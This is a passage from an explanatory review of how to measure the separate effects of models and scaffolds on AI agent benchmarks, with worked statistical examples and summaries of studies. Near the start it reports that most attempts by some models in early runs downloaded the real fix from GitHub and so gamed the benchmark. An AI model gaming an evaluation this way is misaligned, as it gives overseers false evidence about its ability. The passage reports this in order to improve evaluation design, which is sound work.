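The evaluator chooses scaffolds that work in different ways and models from several developers, since models from one developer are more likely to share weaknesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models from five developers in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, and a run ends if the conversation becomes longer than the model can read at once. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add tools for searching and editing files, send longer instructions, and shorten the conversation when it gets too long.

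Every combination of model and scaffold needs the same tasks, containers, grader and internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71 percent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model.

The evaluator should also fix the version of each scaffold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports release rates of more than two a day among popular open-source scaffolds. It tested 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the same model and found no significant improvement in score, while token use nearly doubled.

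Each combination should run more than once, because the differences between scaffolds can change from run to run. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran each of five models in each of five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 attempts. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons). Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

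The budget has to follow the same rule for every combination of model and scaffold. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on molecular simulations and gave each problem 300 seconds plus three times the running time of the reference simulation. It limited time rather than tokens because the simulations take up most of a run and because models divide text into tokens differently.

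Token use is worth recording along with scores. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Finally, the evaluator should register the hypotheses before collecting data, because a grid offers many chances for a false positive. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds at two levels of difficulty on GAIA, which allows 30 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. At a 5 percent threshold, one or two would look significant even if the scaffolds were equally good. Starace had predicted in the registration that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, and the results contradicted this. Registration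 also lets readers see that the experiment departed from its plan, because the plan called for the same tools in every scaffold and one of the three ran with different ones.

### Main effects and interaction

Wang and colleagues write the score of a model m in a scaffold h as a sum:

score = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid. The main effect of a model, α, is its average over all scaffolds minus μ, and the main effect of a scaffold, β, is its average over all models minus μ. The interaction, γ, is what remains of a combination's average score after subtracting μ and both main effects, and ε is a single run's score minus the average for its combination.

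An invented grid with three models and three scaffolds shows how this works. The entries are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Minimal scaffold | Tool-rich scaffold | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 34 | 48 | 53 | 45 |
| **Model B** | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| **Model C** | 76 | 72 | 77 | 75 |
| **Average** | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

The main effect is −15 points for model A and −5 for the minimal scaffold, so without an interaction A would score 60 − 15 − 5 = 40 percent in that scaffold. It scores 34, so the interaction is −6 points. Moving from the minimal to the tool-rich scaffold raises model A's score by 14 points and model B's by 5 but lowers model C's by 4, so the minimal scaffold is the better choice for model C even though the tool-rich one is better on average.

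To test whether an interaction is real, the evaluator can take, for each task, the effect of the scaffold change on model A's outcome and subtract its effect on model C's. The average of these differences is the interaction contrast, here 14 − (−4) = 18 points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

An interaction here is a difference between two models in the effect of changing scaffolds. It is harder to detect than the effect on one model because it combines the noise of two effects. Suppose that changing scaffolds flips 13 percent of outcomes for each model, about equally in both directions, and that the two models' flips are unrelated. On 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the effect on one model and 2.3 points for the difference between the two effects.

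### A grid in which every score is near 60 percent

Now suppose the same experiment gives these scores:

| | Minimal scaffold | Tool-rich scaffold | Planning scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| **Model B** | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| **Model C** | 61 | 59 | 60 |

All the main effects are zero and no interaction exceeds one point, which counts against any explanation specific to one model or one scaffold. If a lack of tools limited agents in the minimal scaffold, the other two columns would be higher. If model A had a weakness of its own, its row would be lower. A single low entry would suggest a poor match between one model and one scaffold.

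The grid does not show whether the systems failed the same tasks. Even if they did, the tasks may not be too hard, because every run used the same grader, time limit and containers, and a fault in any of these could cause shared failures. The grid also needs enough tasks to detect differences between scaffolds. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would miss a real 13-point difference about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

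A flat grid is more convincing if it includes a system that should do worse, such as a much weaker model or a script with no model. If that system also scores 60 percent, the benchmark is not measuring the models. Zhang and colleagues found this on ComtradeBench, where their script nearly matched the top scorers.

### Choosing scaffolds, budgets and the size of the grid

Many evaluators run all models in one reference scaffold. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the best attainable performance requires leading products such as Claude Code. Adapting the scaffold to each model gives higher scores but risks fitting the scaffold to the benchmark.

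A reference scaffold can favour one model heavily. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the CORE-Agent scaffold, while GPT-5.4 solved 20. In their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the two models solved 36 and 37. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have reported a gap of 49 points between models that were otherwise one task apart. (Opus also used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.)

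To support a claim about a ceiling, evaluators should run each model in both the reference scaffold and the scaffold that suits it best. If the ceiling disappears in the second scaffold, the reference scaffold was causing it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that benchmarks offer either a track with one locked scaffold or a track that runs every model in every scaffold. A locked scaffold allows clean comparisons between models but slows work on better scaffolds. If benchmarks only require developers to disclose their scaffold, developers can still pick one that favours their model.

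Giving every scaffold the same budget can still favour some over others. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request and mini-SWE-agent sends 800, so the same token limit leaves them different amounts for the task itself. A limit on steps favours scaffolds that do more in each step. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Max averaged 72 tool calls in 37 steps in OpenCode, and 42 calls in 44 steps in mini-SWE-agent. Evaluators can reduce the problem by setting the limit high enough that few runs reach it, and reporting how many did.

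Equal tuning effort is a different standard from an equal budget, and it can matter more. In Claw-SWE-Bench, a comparison of five scaffolds on coding tasks cited by Liu and Han, one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. That 54.3-point gain is larger than the effect of choosing a different scaffold or model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold shifted scores on that benchmark by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. To equalize tuning effort, an evaluator could give every combination the same number of tuning hours or trial runs, using practice tasks from outside the benchmark.

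A full grid takes a long time to run. One pass through MDGYM's 200 problems takes about 82 hours for a single combination, so Kumar and colleagues ran four models on the full set and eight on a subset of 50 problems. A partial grid takes less time, but filling its gaps requires assuming that model and scaffold don't interact. If the evaluator leaves out model C in the minimal scaffold of the first invented grid, the main effects fitted to the other eight scores predict 62.5 percent for it, but its score in the grid is 76 percent. Evaluators therefore need to run every combination that matters to the conclusion. For a claim about a ceiling, that always includes the strongest model in each scaffold.

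### Results of the controlled comparisons

In the comparisons below, the tasks stayed the same while the scaffold around each model changed. The last column gives the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold, or the range of that difference across models.

| Study | Tasks | Models × scaffolds | Runs of each combination | Best minus worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 445 from SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 |
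| Kumar and colleagues | 50 medium and hard problems from MDGYM | 8 × 3 | mostly 1 | at most 6 for proprietary models |
| Vats and Golev | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 × 3 | 1 | at most 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 from tau-bench | 3 × 4 | 1 | up to 27 |
| Starace | 86 from GAIA, Level 2 | 5 × 3 | 3 | 6 to 28 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 39 from CORE-Bench v1.1 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 to 44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 on finding facts in patient histories | 5 × 5 | 3 | 19 to 44 for the three main models |

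Every figure in the last column is partly noise, because the best of several scores will beat the worst by chance even if the scaffolds are equally good. On the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, rerunning an unchanged system flipped 13 percent of outcomes. At that rate, a score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs, and the best of three runs beats the worst by 6 points on average. The differences on Terminal-Bench Pro are therefore about as large as reruns alone might produce. Vats and Golev's confidence intervals for the difference between two scaffolds include zero for every pair except the one furthest apart.

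The same applies to the tau-bench comparison, where 27 points is four tasks out of 15. The order of the models changed with the scaffold. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences and estimated that the noise in a single run was about as large as the spread they observed.

Liu and Han measured this noise. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped 13 percent of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model flipped 26 percent. They also looked for tasks that suited a particular scaffold. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 tasks on which one scaffold in a pair passed and the other failed in both runs. The same scaffold won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on the other seven, as expected by chance.

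Two combinations of model and scaffold behaved differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds on the 445 tasks. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length, which may explain the gap. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was the best scaffold and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

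The differences on MDGYM were probably also small because no model solved more than eight of the 50 problems (16 percent), which left little room for scaffolds to differ. On the easy problems in the full benchmark, the differences ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 67 percent of the easy problems in Claude Code and 45 percent in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in OpenHands. Effects in opposite directions cancel in the averages, and Kumar and colleagues found a significant interaction but no significant main effect of the scaffold.

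### The largest differences

The 28-point difference on GAIA is between two scores for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56 percent in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It scored 84 percent in a scaffold that gives the roles of planner, actor and reviewer to separate calls to the model. Those scores exclude runs that ended in a software error at the model's provider, which mostly affected the more elaborate scaffolds. Excluding them amounts to assuming that they would have gone as well as the other runs. If they count as failures, the difference is 14 points.

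The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two had, and it had no text editor. The plan-first scaffold, which writes a complete plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the planner-actor-reviewer scaffold, and Opus gained about as much from either, so the tools may explain much of the gain. But design can matter by itself. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23 percent in the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its scores in ReAct and in the planner-actor-reviewer scaffold, which had the same tools as the plan-first one.

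Starace's statistical test showed a strong interaction (p < 0.0001). Among the Anthropic models, the difference between scaffolds on the easier questions shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder questions, the difference was 26, 22 and 28 points for the same three models. Better models depended less on the scaffold, but only on the easier questions.

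The 44-point difference on CORE-Bench is between GPT-5.4's scores in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, both at medium reasoning effort. Nadgir and colleagues traced most of the difference to how the agents worked. In CORE-Agent, the model got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 56 percent of cases, against 1 percent in Codex CLI, often because it had given up on running the paper's code. Answers obtained this way as a last resort were right only about half the time. Across all the models, attempts that repaired the original code succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for attempts that rewrote it. Harder tasks may be more likely to lead to a rewrite, so that comparison may overstate the benefit of repairing the code. But the difference was almost as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both.

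### Developers' own scaffolds

Developers build products such as Claude Code around their own models. An earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, found that proprietary models had an advantage in their developers' scaffolds, according to *Harness-Bench* (2026), but later tests of coding agents found little advantage. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code was ahead by about 2 points, a difference that was not significant after correction.

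METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested whether the scaffold affects its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one rated highest. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

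The token budget was a possible explanation. Opus had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold, and Opus in Claude Code was still gaining as it approached its limit. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also read runs from tasks where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them.

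Each model ran in a different pair of scaffolds, so the comparison did not cover every combination. METR's preliminary results from the missing combinations suggest that model and scaffold interact, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe. Claude Code and Codex may also be at a disadvantage in such tests because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

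### Why leaderboards cannot replace the experiment

Scaffolds appear to matter more in leaderboard data than in most of these experiments. Liu and colleagues identified the model and scaffold behind some of the SWE-bench Verified entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine scaffolds, which solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models that appear in at least two scaffolds, the median range is 15.6 points.

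The order of the scaffolds also depends on the model. Agentless and epam-ai-run rank in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the opposite order with GPT-4o, with an interaction of 15.1 points. AutoCodeRover and epam-ai-run also swap places. Liu and colleagues could test nine interactions, and six were significant after correction. No fixed adjustment for the scaffold could therefore turn these entries into a ranking of models.

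These are differences between submissions, and a submission's score depends on more than the scaffold and model it names. Three submissions combining epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold had presumably changed between submissions while its name stayed the same. A team that spends months on a scaffold also adjusts its prompts, tools and retries to its chosen model, so a high score may reflect the scaffold's design, the amount of work, or the match with that model. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their ranges as associations, not as effects of the scaffold.

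Teams also choose which combinations to submit. Suppose three teams each own one scaffold from the first invented grid, try all three models and submit their best result. All three will choose model C, and the leaderboard will show 76, 72 and 77 percent. This looks like a shared ceiling in the mid-70s that hardly depends on the scaffold. In the full grid, model A's score varies by 19 points depending on the scaffold, but no team submits model A's results. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found 34 scaffolds and 30 models but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

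### When the scaffold matters

Scaffolds tend to matter least when they offer similar tools and the model is already good at the kind of task. On the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, its scores ranged only from 93.1 to 95.1 percent. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Its lead was only 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model, but it was larger with the mid-range DeepSeek models than with the weakest one. Hu and colleagues seem to have run each combination only once, so the 3.3-point narrowing among the Qwen models could easily be noise.

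Strong models gained more from the elaborate scaffold, OpenCode, on a less familiar kind of task. In ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate a whole program by studying the original's behavior. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5. Most of the weaker models did not benefit consistently. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models on problems like those in SWE-bench, which would make the models less dependent on a scaffold for such problems.

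The scaffold matters most when it stops the model from finishing. In two of the four kinds of task that Wang and colleagues used, the agent had to submit an answer, and the share of attempts in which it did so differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, most models' scores differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds.

Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. Without the part that summarises old conversation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44 to about 5 percent, because the conversation exceeded the token limit in 67 of 72 attempts. On clinical calculations, the same change had almost no effect. Removing the planning tool lowered the browser-task success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 18 points but did not lower Qwen's.

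Scaffolds can also score alike because they share a weakness. Two products may both make the model find its tools through a search function, or both cut off long outputs, and two scaffolds with different names may run much the same simple loop. A grid of such scaffolds shows little difference between them even if a better design would raise every score.

Low scores in several scaffolds can wrongly suggest that tasks are beyond a model. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0, 3, 0 and 0 percent in four scaffolds, but 26 percent in the fifth, Claude Code. In two of the four, Hermes and Codex, it used 0.22 and 0.10 million tokens per attempt, compared with 4.09 million in Claude Code, so it was stopping long before it had worked through the task.

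The four scaffolds may have failed for different reasons, but Wang and colleagues found one cause that can affect several of them. Some scaffolds make the model search for a tool and then call it through a special command. Models often found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the call. Turning off this search in Hermes raised Qwen's score on 12 browser tasks from 17 to 50 percent. If all five scaffolds had worked this way, scores would have been low in every column of the grid, and adding more models that made the same mistake would have made the tasks look even harder.

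A crossed design tests each scaffold as a whole, so it can't detect a fault that they all share. To find such a fault, the evaluator has to change the suspect part of one scaffold and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues did this on one type of ComtradeBench task. In the original scaffold, seven models submitted identical files, so they tied even under the corrected grader. When the scaffold instead left the important decisions to the models, their scores under that grader ranged from 0 to 1.

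## Dividing the variation between model, scaffold and task

A crossed experiment can cover only a few models and scaffolds. Public leaderboards cover many more, but most combinations of model and scaffold are missing. Two statistical methods use this incomplete data to estimate how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the differences between systems. The result is usually given as a variance share, the fraction of the spread in ability between systems that comes from one source. Published estimates range from nearly all of the spread coming from the model to nearly all of it coming from the scaffold, mainly because researchers have compared different systems and divided different quantities. Variance shares cannot be used to identify the cause of a limit that affects every system equally.

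### The item response equation

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applies it to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each scored on all 500 tasks. For a given run and task, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − x·β − ε

where p is the probability that the run solves the task. The left side is the log odds of success, measured in logits. A value of 0 means a 50 percent chance, 1 means 73 percent and −2 means 12 percent.

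The intercept, β₀, sets the general level for all runs on all tasks. The model effect, μ, is how far the run's model is above or below the average model, and the scaffold effect, γ, is how far its scaffold is above or below the average scaffold. The pair term, δ, is the part of the run's ability that these two effects leave unexplained. Of the two task terms, x·β is the difficulty predicted from known features (Bulut uses the software project that the task comes from), and ε is the rest of the difficulty. The run's ability is μ + γ + δ, and the task's difficulty is x·β + ε − β₀.

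Suppose a model with an effect of 1.0 runs in a scaffold with an effect of 0.5, and the pair term is −0.2. The run's ability is the sum of these, 1.3. On a task with a difficulty of 0.3, the log odds of success are 1, so the chance of success is 73 percent. On a task with a difficulty of 3.3, the log odds are −2 and the chance is 12 percent.

Bulut treats the effects as random draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. The model's share is its variance divided by the sum of the variances for model, scaffold and pair. This sum excludes the variance for task difficulty.

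### The pair term

If the pair term is always zero, a system's ability is the model's effect plus the scaffold's. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses this additive form on four coding benchmarks and concludes that model and scaffold combine without interaction. Its equation predicted results well for combinations left out of the fitting. Given one success and one failure on SWE-bench Verified, the equation assigned the higher probability to the success 93.0 percent of the time. Using only each task's average success rate gave 85.2 percent, and an equation fitted to all the data, including the held-out results, gave 94.9 percent.

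However, good prediction is weak evidence that model and scaffold effects add together. Ge and colleagues also tried rules under which a system is only as good as the better of its two parts, or the worse. In a related test, adding the two parts scored 93.9 percent, and the other two rules each scored 93.7, although the three rules make very different claims about how models and scaffolds combine. A high score on this measure depends mostly on identifying which tasks are hard. Bulut found that within a single run, the tasks' average success rates separated successes from failures as well as the full equation did.

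A likelihood ratio test is more direct. Bulut fits the equation with and without the pair term and doubles the difference in log likelihood, a measure of how well each version fits the results. If the pair term were unnecessary, the doubled difference would exceed 3.84 at most 5 percent of the time. It was 228 on SWE-bench Verified, so the additive form does not hold exactly. Liu and colleagues also found significant interactions between particular models and scaffolds.

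A significant term for model-scaffold pairs does not prove that model and scaffold interact, because the term also includes run-to-run variation and the effects of other differences between runs, such as scaffold version and attempt budget. When Bulut predicted the ability of repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold, the 95 percent intervals contained the ability measured on all 500 tasks only 58 percent of the time.

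Errors in the records also end up in the pair term. Two runs had task files that contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6 percent, but its file marked every task as failed. Bulut dropped both runs because keeping them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

### The connected core

The equation can separate a model's effect from its scaffold's only if each also appears with other partners. Suppose a team runs its own model in its own scaffold and nobody else uses either. If the system is 2 logits above average, the model could be strong and the scaffold average, or the reverse. The method then splits the 2 logits in proportion to the variances estimated from the whole leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, it would assign about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, regardless of their actual contributions.

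Of the leaderboard's 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of its 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. (Bulut counts each undisclosed model as a separate model, and each combination of several models as one.) He therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core. Starting from all the runs, he repeatedly removed those whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until none remained to remove. This left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds.

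He did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. Every submission to its leaderboard runs in the same evaluation harness and is expected to include five attempts per task, and many more of its models appear in several scaffolds.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 109 that name a single model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
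| SWE-bench Verified, connected core of 35 | 81% (54 to 93) | 14% (2 to 39) | 5% (2 to 14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82 to 93) | 8% (4 to 14) | 4% (2 to 6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core of 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Bulut reports bootstrap intervals, shown in brackets, for two of the five rows. The intervals for the SWE-bench core are wide enough that the scaffold share there could be as high as on the full leaderboard. A test for dropping the scaffold effect from the core was not significant (p = 0.11).

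The scaffold's share fell from 38 to 14 percent mostly because the models in the core differ more. The scaffold variance fell from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the core would have been 30 percent. A variance share therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on how much the scaffold changes results.

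The Terminal-Bench figures are more precise, and two further checks support them. Bulut estimated the model effects without any runs from Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. Across 25 models, these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. He also predicted the scores of runs he had left out, using only their model and scaffold. The average error was 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 when he used the average of the same model's other runs as the prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, the errors were 7.4 and 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold did not improve the prediction.

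### Reliability when the tasks or scaffolds change

The other method, generalizability theory, estimates whether a ranking would survive if the evaluator replaced the tasks or scaffolds with others of the same kind. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs. Their data cover 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. For a benchmark with t tasks, on which every model runs in s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

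V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)]

V stands for variance, in squared logits. V(model) is the variance of the models' average abilities. V(task × model) is the variance that arises because different models do better on different tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is the variance that arises because different models do better in different scaffolds. V(residual) is the remaining variance in a single result, which the method fixes at π²/3, or about 3.29. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured abilities and the abilities they would show on average over all tasks and scaffolds of that kind.

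As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by t disappear, and reliability approaches

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

This value is below 1 whenever models respond differently to scaffolds. Adding tasks makes the estimates for the same few scaffolds more precise but provides no information about other scaffolds.

Reliability is higher for a ranking of complete systems, because differences between scaffolds are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The formula becomes A / (A + B/t), where A is V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold) and B is V(task × model) + V(task × scaffold) + V(residual).

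To illustrate the difference, suppose a benchmark has V(model) = 0.6, V(scaffold) = 0.5, V(model × scaffold) = 0.4, V(task × model) = 0.8 and V(task × scaffold) = 1.0.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability for ranking models | Reliability for ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 500 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 scaffolds | unlimited | 0.75 | 1.00 |
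| 50 tasks, 8 scaffolds | 400 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Quadrupling the number of scaffolds improves the ranking of models much more than using ten times as many tasks, which barely helps, and it takes fewer than half as many runs.

The real benchmarks follow the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of systems but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by less than 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on live websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

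They also estimate how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

A leaderboard can therefore rank its entries reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is best. Likewise, when two systems tie at a shared ceiling, a benchmark may reliably show that the systems are equally good without showing that their models are.

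### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Bulut concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. It attributes 41.4 percent of the explained variance to the model and 1.5 percent to the scaffold.

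*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defends the opposite view, which it calls the Binding Constraint Thesis. Under this thesis, when models have comparable ability, the scaffold often affects scores on long tasks at least as much as the choice of model does. The main evidence is an experiment that ran every combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The variance between scaffolds for a given model averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average variance between models for a given scaffold (2.37).

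The scaffold accounts for about 88 percent of the variance in those nine scores, the model for 3 percent, and the pairing of the two for the rest. This is almost the reverse of the result for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. The experiment used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. Its scaffolds were deliberately different. The simplest did not retry failed tool calls or shorten long conversations, while the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Ríos-García and colleagues instead compared models of very unequal strength, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two fairly similar scaffolds, ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop.

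In the invented benchmark, variances of 0.6 for the model, 0.5 for the scaffold and 0.4 for the pair give shares of 40, 33 and 27 percent. If the evaluator chooses models of similar ability, so that the model variance falls to 0.06, the shares become 6, 52 and 42 percent, even though the scaffolds have the same effects as before.

In the crossed experiment, the three models scored so close together that their differences may be noise. If reruns flip 13 percent of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's tests, three equally good models would show a variance of about 2.2 by chance, close to the observed 2.37.

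The paper also reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Six is the most that three scaffolds allow, but all six reversals would occur almost half the time if the models were exactly tied and their order in each scaffold were random. The experiment is good evidence that the scaffold can change scores by 8 to 13 points. But the models were chosen for their similar scores, which made a small model variance likely, so the ratio of 7.8 is weak evidence about models in general.

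The thesis covers only models of comparable ability, so Bulut's results do not refute it. Someone choosing among all available models should expect the model to matter most, but once the choice is down to the best few, improving the scaffold may help more.

Sparse data also contribute to the disagreement. Liu and colleagues modeled scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect, using entries whose models and scaffolds also appear in other combinations. Scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9. This is only weak evidence that the two are of similar importance, because the fit used 16 parameters for 20 combinations of model and scaffold, and a range depends only on the best and worst cases.

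Hardy and colleagues pooled their nine benchmarks and found about even odds that performance varied more between models than between scaffolds. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds had run on only one benchmark, so the data provide little evidence of how much scaffolds differ in general. The interval for the standard deviation between scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74 logits, which includes the estimate of 0.78 for models.

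Studies also measure different outcomes. In the post *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined accuracy at a given price, using 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Price and benchmark together explained about half the variation in accuracy (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a separate effect for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

Adjusting for price is useful to a buyer, since some scaffolds matched the accuracy of others at about a hundredth of the cost. But it probably understates the effect of the model, because stronger models usually cost more and the adjustment removes part of the difference between them. Each model also has a single effect across all the benchmarks it ran on, while most scaffold effects apply to only one benchmark.

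Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4 percent of the variation to reasoning ability, which they measured with separate test questions for each model in each field. That share may therefore include some differences between fields as well as between models. The field and the breadth of the problem accounted for another 30.1 percent. Bulut's shares leave out the tasks, so the 81 percent model share in that study does not measure the same thing as the 41.4 percent.

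Scaffolds can also have large effects on individual models even when they explain little of the overall variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, directly and in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes. Yet on questions that test whether a model flatters the user, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

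### Why variance shares cannot explain a common limit

All of these shares describe differences between systems, while a shared ceiling is something the systems have in common. In the item response equation, a common limit appears in the intercept and the task difficulties. When we compare two runs on the same task, those terms are identical and cancel:

log odds of run 1 − log odds of run 2 = ability of run 1 − ability of run 2

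If every task became one logit harder, every system's score would fall, but the abilities and the variance shares would stay the same. This would be true whether the cause was a stricter grader, a shorter time limit or harder problems.

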